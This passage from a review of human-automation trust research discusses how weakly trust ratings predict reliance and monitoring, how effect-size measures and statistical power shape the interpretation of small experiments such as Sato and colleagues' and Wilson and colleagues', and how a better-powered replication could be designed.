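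Trust and dependence can change together even when the correlation between them across people is low. Patton and Wickens also reviewed experiments that varied an aid's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. Suppose a group with a less reliable aid has an average trust rating of 50 out of 100 and accepts 60% of the aid's advice, while a group with a more reliable aid has an average rating of 70 and accepts 70%. Within each group, the people who trust the aid most may still accept no more of its advice than anyone else.

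Daly's correlation of 0.68 was higher partly because the story about an attack lowered both trust and use. Most experiments on stakes give everyone an equally reliable aid, so they lack this reason for trust and use to vary together.

### Trust and gaze

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments to test whether people who trust an aid more look less often at it or at the information behind it. Participants with higher performance-based trust looked at the automated monitoring task less. Process-based and purpose-based trust showed no such relation, so a single overall trust score could have hidden the result.

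Patton reports an average correlation of −0.14 between trust and monitoring across four studies. One correlation was positive (0.35), meaning that people with more trust in the aid looked for additional information more often. Participants in that study had to request the information, which takes more effort than a glance, so Patton also calculated the average without that study. The result was −0.31, which would account for nearly 10% of the differences in monitoring.

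The stronger figure rests on little evidence. It is the simple average of three correlations, two from an article with 35 participants and one from an article with six, so the correlation based on six people counts as much as each of the other two. A 2025 meta-analysis in the journal *Human Factors* found that the relation between eye tracking and trust was not robust across measures and designs.

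The correlation for glances also cannot be assumed to apply to more deliberate checking, such as opening the readings on the virtual ramp, because such checking may depend much more on the effort it takes.

### From a change in trust to a change in behaviour

If stakes change trust slightly, and trust is only weakly related to behaviour, the resulting change in behaviour should be smaller still. Under simple assumptions, its size is

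change in behaviour through trust = change in trust × correlation between trust and behaviour

with both changes in standard deviations. Suppose a threat lowers trust by 0.2 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.15, dependence should fall by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's acceptance rates is 15 percentage points, that is a fall of 0.45 points, or less than one acceptance in 200.

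| Correlation between trust and dependence | Change in dependence, in standard deviations | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (Patton's average) | −0.03 | −0.45 points |
| 0.30 (twice that) | −0.06 | −0.9 points |
| 0.68 (Daly's experiment) | −0.14 | −2 points |

The second row matters because the average correlation may understate how closely trust and behaviour are linked for people who have something to lose. According to the vulnerability argument, the link should be closer under risk, and Chancey and Handley's results partly support this. Patton's average does not separate studies with stakes from studies without them. Imprecise questionnaires also lower the measured correlation, so trust itself may be more closely related to behaviour than the ratings are. Even if the true correlation were twice as high, a small change in trust would have very little effect on how often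 people accepted the aid's output.

The calculation could also overstate the effect, because it attributes the whole correlation to trust's influence on behaviour. Some of the correlation may instead reflect people's general caution, or trust ratings they adjusted to fit what they had just done.

Sato and colleagues' results are consistent with this calculation. Under heavy load, the two groups' trust ratings differed by 5.63 points, but the threat had no clear effect on behaviour. Even if that difference were half a standard deviation, a correlation of 0.15 between trust and behaviour would imply a behavioural difference of less than 0.08 standard deviations. With 19 people in each group, the experiment had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

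Stakes can also change behaviour without changing trust, as the cost model predicts. This direct effect can be much larger than the effect through trust, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose a penalty directly increases checking by 0.3 standard deviations but also raises trust by 0.2, perhaps because people appreciate help more when they need it. If the correlation between trust and checking is −0.15, the extra trust reduces checking by 0.03, so checking still rises by 0.27.

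On the virtual ramp, an experimenter who had collected only trust ratings would have concluded that the height made no difference.

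## How to read a small effect in a trust experiment, and when it matters

Most effects of stakes and workload on trust are small, uncertain or both. How small an effect looks depends on which measure of effect size the researchers report.

### One interaction on three scales

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If two groups' trust ratings average 45 and 51, and the standard deviation in each group is 12, d is 6 / 12 = 0.5. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

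Eta squared measures give the share of the variation in scores that is associated with a factor in the experiment, but they differ in which variation they count. Suppose everyone rates an aid under both light and heavy load, and some people give higher ratings than others throughout. Partial eta squared for the effect of load leaves out these steady differences between people, while generalized eta squared includes them. Olejnik and Algina (2003), in *Generalized Eta and Omega Squared Statistics*, proposed the generalized version because an experiment's design can greatly change the share of variation that a factor seems to explain. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an example with two sets of scores that average 7.7 and 8.7. Partial eta squared is 0.26 if the scores come from different people and 0.71 if the same people supplied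 both sets.

Sato and colleagues reported a generalized eta squared of 0.02 for the interaction between workload and the threat of a repeated session. Their test statistic was F = 7.04, with 1 and 36 degrees of freedom (the paper misprints these as 36 and 7). The other two measures follow from it:

partial eta squared = 7.04 / (7.04 + 36) = 0.16

d = √7.04 × √(1/19 + 1/19) = 0.86

Here, d compares the two groups of 19 people on how much each person's trust changed between light and heavy load.

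| Measure | Value | Cohen's label |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized eta squared | 0.02 | Small |
| Partial eta squared | 0.16 | Medium |
| d for changes in trust | 0.86 | Large |

All three values describe the same difference of 6.73 points. Calculated from the published statistics, the standard deviation was about 12 points for the trust ratings but only about 8 for the changes in trust, because people who gave high ratings under one load usually gave high ratings under the other. The difference is a little over half of the first standard deviation and most of the second. The standard deviation of the ratings is more useful for judging how much the threat matters compared with ordinary differences between operators, and that of the changes is more useful for testing whether the threat changed people's response to load.

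Comparing figures from different papers can therefore be misleading. Hoesterey and Onnasch reported a partial eta squared of 0.06 for the interaction between height and type of aid. On the same measure, that effect is less than half as large as Sato and colleagues' effect, even though Sato and colleagues reported a figure of only 0.02.

### What a small experiment can detect

Power is the probability that an experiment will give a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power, which leaves a 20% risk of missing the effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. As Lakens explains, this means they treat a false positive as four times as serious as a miss. That ranking is debatable in safety research, where overlooking a real rise in overreliance could be the worse mistake.

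The table applies this to an experiment that compares two separate groups. The last column gives the average of only the significant results in the right direction.

| True d | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with 19 per group | Average significant estimate with 19 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 9% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 32% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 67% | 1.0 |

With 19 people per group, only estimates above about 0.66 reach significance. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction is more than three times the true effect. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of replication problems in research on human-robot interaction, calls this the "winner's curse".

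Sato and colleagues' d of 0.86 is hard to interpret because experiments with the same sample size that find a significant effect will report an average d of 0.8 to 1.0 whether the true effect is small, medium or large. Sato and colleagues used Bayes factors instead of a significance threshold, but selecting results that pass any demanding cut-off exaggerates effects in the same way. The 95% confidence interval for their interaction runs from about 1.6 to 11.9 points. Across that range, the groups' changes would differ by anywhere from a third of a point to more than two points per statement on the 12-point scale.

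An imprecise questionnaire makes real effects look smaller. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 30% of the variation in its scores is random error. A true d of 0.5 then shrinks to about 0.5 × √0.7 = 0.42, and the experimenter needs about 91 people per group instead of 64. Pearson and colleagues found a reliability of 0.49 for their workload ratings, which would raise the number to about 130.

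An unconvincing threat also shrinks the measured effect. If it changes trust by half a standard deviation among the half of participants who believe it, and not at all among the rest, the average effect is 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 250 people per group, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the sample needed. A weak workload manipulation causes the same problem. Sato and colleagues' two settings barely changed reported workload, so their experiment could easily have missed an effect of being busy.

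Interactions usually need the largest samples. Suppose heavy load lowers trust by half a standard deviation without a threat and by a quarter with one. Detecting the larger fall takes 128 people in two groups. Detecting that the threat halves the fall takes about 2,000 people if each of the four conditions has its own group. The interaction is half as large as the fall without a threat, which quadruples the sample needed. It is also a difference between two differences, so its estimate is twice as uncertain for the same number of people, which quadruples the sample again.

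### An Army experiment that missed its planned effect

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), US Army researchers Wilson, Long and colleagues planned for a very large effect but found almost none. They wanted two versions of an aid that drone operators would trust to different degrees, so that later experiments could test how fatigue affects trust. In a simulated 60-minute mission, 22 operators searched for a target while the aid alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or reject each alert. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the rest.

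Based on earlier research, Wilson and colleagues expected a d of 1.0 and planned to recruit 34 people, but pandemic restrictions left them with 22. On both trust questionnaires, the two groups differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

This doesn't show that operators trust a 90% accurate aid and a 70% accurate one equally. With 11 people per group, only a difference above about 0.89 could have been significant. The confidence interval extended about that far on either side of the estimate, so the true effect could have been zero or close to the one the study was planned to detect. It is also risky to choose a sample size based on effects from earlier papers, because the winner's curse may have inflated them.

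Wilson and colleagues then split the same 22 people into three groups by their fatigue ratings after the mission. The most tired operators trusted the more accurate aid 5.02 points more than the less accurate one, compared with 1.38 points in the middle group and 0.41 among the least tired. The interaction between fatigue and accuracy was significant, and a key finding, in their view, is that tired operators give more weight to an aid's accuracy.

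The evidence for it is weak. Two aids and three levels of fatigue make six cells, with fewer than four people in each on average. Wilson and colleagues also used three of the five fatigue questions, chose the cut-offs between levels and adjusted for simulator experience. If researchers make such choices after seeing the data, a pattern is more likely to appear by chance. *Crisis Ahead?* makes a similar point about multiple tests: if a researcher runs five, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 23%. All the operators took part after a working day of 12 hours or more, so even the "low fatigue" group may not have been rested.

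### Small effects over many decisions

A small effect can have large consequences if it recurs often enough. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, borrow an example from the psychologist Robert Abelson. A baseball player's batting skill correlates at only about 0.06 with success in a single turn at bat. But a player bats about 550 times in a season, so differences in skill add up and help decide which teams reach the playoffs and which come last.

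Funder and Ozer also object to squaring correlations, which turns a correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence into "only 2%" of the differences in dependence. In their example, a player flips a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The total winnings have a correlation of 0.45 with the nickel's result and 0.89 with the dime's, so the dime correctly appears to matter twice as much. Squaring gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime appear to matter four times as much. They prefer to compare an effect with familiar ones. Taking drugs such as ibuprofen has a correlation of about 0.14 with pain relief, almost the same as Patton's average for trust and dependence.

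In *Small Effects*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argue by analogy with genetics that complex psychological phenomena have many causes, so any one cause is likely to have only a small effect. They think journals that demand large effects reward inflated results and overlook the small effects that are most likely to be real. Trust in automation could well have many causes with small effects too, given how many factors appear in models such as Parasuraman and Riley's.

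Suppose the operators in a workplace receive 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 2% (20) are wrong, and accept 30% of the wrong ones without checking, or 6 a day. If a heavier workload raises the 30% to 33%, they accept 6.6 a day. The correlation between workload and accepting an error is only about 0.03, but the change adds 219 accepted errors a year (0.6 × 365).

Whether 219 errors matter depends on their consequences and on what the operators gain by checking less. Operators who can't tell in advance which recommendations are wrong will presumably also check fewer of the correct ones, which saves them 30 checks a day. If each check takes half a minute and each accepted error takes less than 25 minutes to correct, they save more time than they lose. If the recommendations are about drug doses, time is the wrong measure because an accepted error can harm a patient.

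An effect of this size would be very hard to detect. To have 80% power to distinguish 30% from 33%, a researcher would need about 3,800 wrong recommendations under each workload, even if every decision were independent. The workplace would take more than six months to produce that many under each workload. A laboratory experiment with six false alarms per person would need more than 600 people per group.

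### Whether small effects add up

The figure of 219 assumes that the three-point difference lasts all year. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), who answer Götz and colleagues in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, argue that anyone who claims a small effect accumulates should provide evidence or at least testable reasoning.

*Not all effects are indispensable* (Anvari, Kievit and colleagues) describes processes that can strengthen or weaken an effect outside the laboratory. One is habituation. Operators may get used to a heavier workload, just as people on the virtual ramp came to see the height as less risky. People may also counteract an effect. For example, an operator who spends an afternoon repairing the damage from one accepted error may check more carefully for weeks. But one accepted error can also corrupt information used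 in later decisions, so the harm could grow faster than the simple multiplication implies.

An effect can also differ between groups of people. Anvari and colleagues cite US marriage programmes that drew on research with middle-class couples but served poorer ones. The programmes helped at one site, made no difference at six and did harm at another. Results from students who fear a longer laboratory session may transfer just as unevenly to pilots and nurses.

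Anvari and colleagues also worry that researchers now use the argument for small effects too freely. Of the first 48 papers to cite Götz and colleagues, 31 did so to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered reasons why the effect might not matter.

The two sides agree on more than this dispute suggests. Funder and Ozer themselves mention habituation, and they defend small effects only when researchers have estimated them reliably. They calculate that distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero requires about 1,500 people.

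A small estimate may also reflect something other than the effect being studied. Primbs and colleagues argue that many psychological scales are too coarse to separate small effects from measurement error. In large enough data sets, nearly all psychological variables also correlate slightly with one another, with correlations of up to 0.10 by one estimate. Patton's average of 0.15 is not far above that. Random assignment protects experiments on stakes from these background correlations, but not from every bias. For instance, an experimenter who delivers a threat in person may make the whole session feel more serious. The smaller the effect, the more easily a bias like this could explain all of it.

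Funder and Ozer also think a correlation of 0.40 or higher is likely to be a gross overestimate. Sato and colleagues' interaction had a partial eta squared of 0.16, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.40. A reader could therefore dismiss the interaction as too small on one measure and doubt it as too large on another.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result is not evidence that an effect is negligible. To find such evidence, a researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest that would matter in practice or theory. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large or larger in either direction. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether it lies entirely within the chosen limits.

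If we take 3 points as the smallest difference that matters on Sato and colleagues' 5-to-60 scale of performance-based trust, their published figures allow two rough equivalence tests.

| Comparison | Difference in trust | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy load compared with light load | −0.1 | −2.2 to 2.0 | Smaller than 3 points |
| Threat compared with no threat | 2.3 | About −4 to 9 | Inconclusive |

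Neither difference was statistically significant, but only the first can be shown to be small. That result applies only to the average across the two groups, whose trust changed in opposite directions. The threat's effect is more uncertain because it was estimated by comparing different people.

Using Bayes factors instead does not make up for a small sample. With 19 people in each of two groups, a common default Bayes factor cannot favour "no difference" by much more than three to one, even if the two averages are identical. The result also depends on which effect sizes the researcher considered plausible beforehand. If the test allows for large effects, a very small but real effect will tend to look like no effect until the sample is large.

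The 3-point limit is only an illustration, and researchers should be able to defend the limit they choose. Primbs and colleagues recommend judging an effect against its costs, or against other effects in the same area. With a decision aid, this is easier for behaviour than for trust, because a manager can work out how many extra accepted errors would justify hiring another operator, but would struggle to put a price on 3 points of trust.

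### How often researchers explain their sample sizes

Many papers don't give readers enough information to make these judgements. Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, checked every article that the journal *Human Factors* published in those five years for practices such as explaining the sample size, registering the study in advance and sharing the data. Most articles mentioned none. In the neighbouring field of human-robot interaction, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, found that only five of 68 experimental papers from two conferences reported a power analysis.

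Readers often can't check the sample size calculations that researchers do report. *An evaluation of reproducibility and errors in published sample size calculations* (2024) covers 95 calculations made with G*Power, a popular free program. For 71 of them, the published details were too sparse to show whether the calculation was correct. The program is easy to misuse for mixed designs, such as those in which each person experiences one level of stakes but both levels of load. A researcher who enters an ordinary partial eta squared under the default settings can get only about a quarter of the sample the experiment needs. Only three of the 36 calculations for mixed designs clearly used the non-default option.

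The median sample size in psychology grew from 40 in 1995 to 56.5 in 2006 and 122.5 in 2019, according to *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time*, which covers 3,176 studies. Many experiments on stakes and automation are still small by this standard. Sato and colleagues recruited 40 people, and Johnson recruited 60 as recently as 2026. Marcoccia and colleagues' three experiments with money at stake are exceptions, with more than 800 people each.

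Replication could make up for some of this. Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, found that 8.6% of 550 studies in the journal explicitly aimed to replicate earlier work, more than in some related fields. However, about three-quarters of these replications shared at least one author with the original. Sato and colleagues' experiment, published elsewhere, also shared two authors with the study it replicated, by Karpinsky and colleagues. Researchers who replicate their own work are likely to reuse the same equipment, instructions and habits of analysis, so they can repeat a flaw they didn't notice the first time.

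Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, is harsher about experiments on people who make decisions with AI. After reading hundreds of papers in search of ideas for financial services, Collins complains of weak theory, small samples, too much flexibility in analysis and very little preregistration. Fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. When Collins asked authors for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, but most never replied. These figures come from one person's reading, not a systematic sample, but they are a reason to follow Collins's advice to change one's mind only slightly after a single striking result and to wait for independent, preregistered replications.

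### An experiment that could detect the interaction

Lakens (2023), in *Sample Size Justification*, describes six ways to justify a sample size and urges researchers to do so before they collect data. A new experiment on consequences and workload could base its sample size on the smallest interaction worth detecting. Suppose this is again 3 points, so that a penalty changes the difference in trust between light and heavy load by that amount. This is a little under half the size of the interaction Sato and colleagues found.

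The experiment would need about 2,000 people if each of the four conditions had a separate group. If everyone worked under both loads and only the penalty differed between groups, about 107 people per group would give 80% power, provided that people's changes in trust varied as much as in Sato and colleagues' experiment. With about 120 per group, an equivalence test would also have roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point interaction if no interaction existed.

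The penalty should be real, and participants should know exactly what triggers it. The penalty should apply only to decisions made with the aid. The experimenter should measure perceived risk under both workload levels, not just after practice.

A pilot study should confirm that the heavier load makes people feel busier. The fuel-management task from Sato's thesis is one option, but a task that requires remembering or reading would resemble the work in more jobs. The extra work should not change the aided task or the aid's accuracy.

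The aid should give a specific diagnosis without proposing an action, and participants should be able to accept it or open the underlying readings. Participants should also complete a trust questionnaire and estimate what percentage of the diagnoses are correct. The estimate would help separate their opinion of the aid's accuracy from their need for it.

Behavioural measures need their own power calculation, in which the number of errors the aid makes is as important as the number of participants. If someone accepts 30% of wrong diagnoses on average and sees only six, chance gives their acceptance rate a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. With 24 wrong diagnoses, this falls to 9 points. But an aid that is right 90% of the time has to give 240 diagnoses to make 24 errors, which would take almost two hours at Sato and colleagues' rate of one event every 29 seconds. The experimenter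 could spread the work over several sessions, use a less reliable aid or recruit more people. The checking rate is easier to estimate because it can be measured on correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones.

Ideally, a laboratory with no connection to the original experiment would run this one. It should register its main outcome, exclusion rules and analysis before recruiting anyone. It should also publish each participant's anonymised ratings and decisions under both workloads, so that other researchers can calculate whichever effect size they need.
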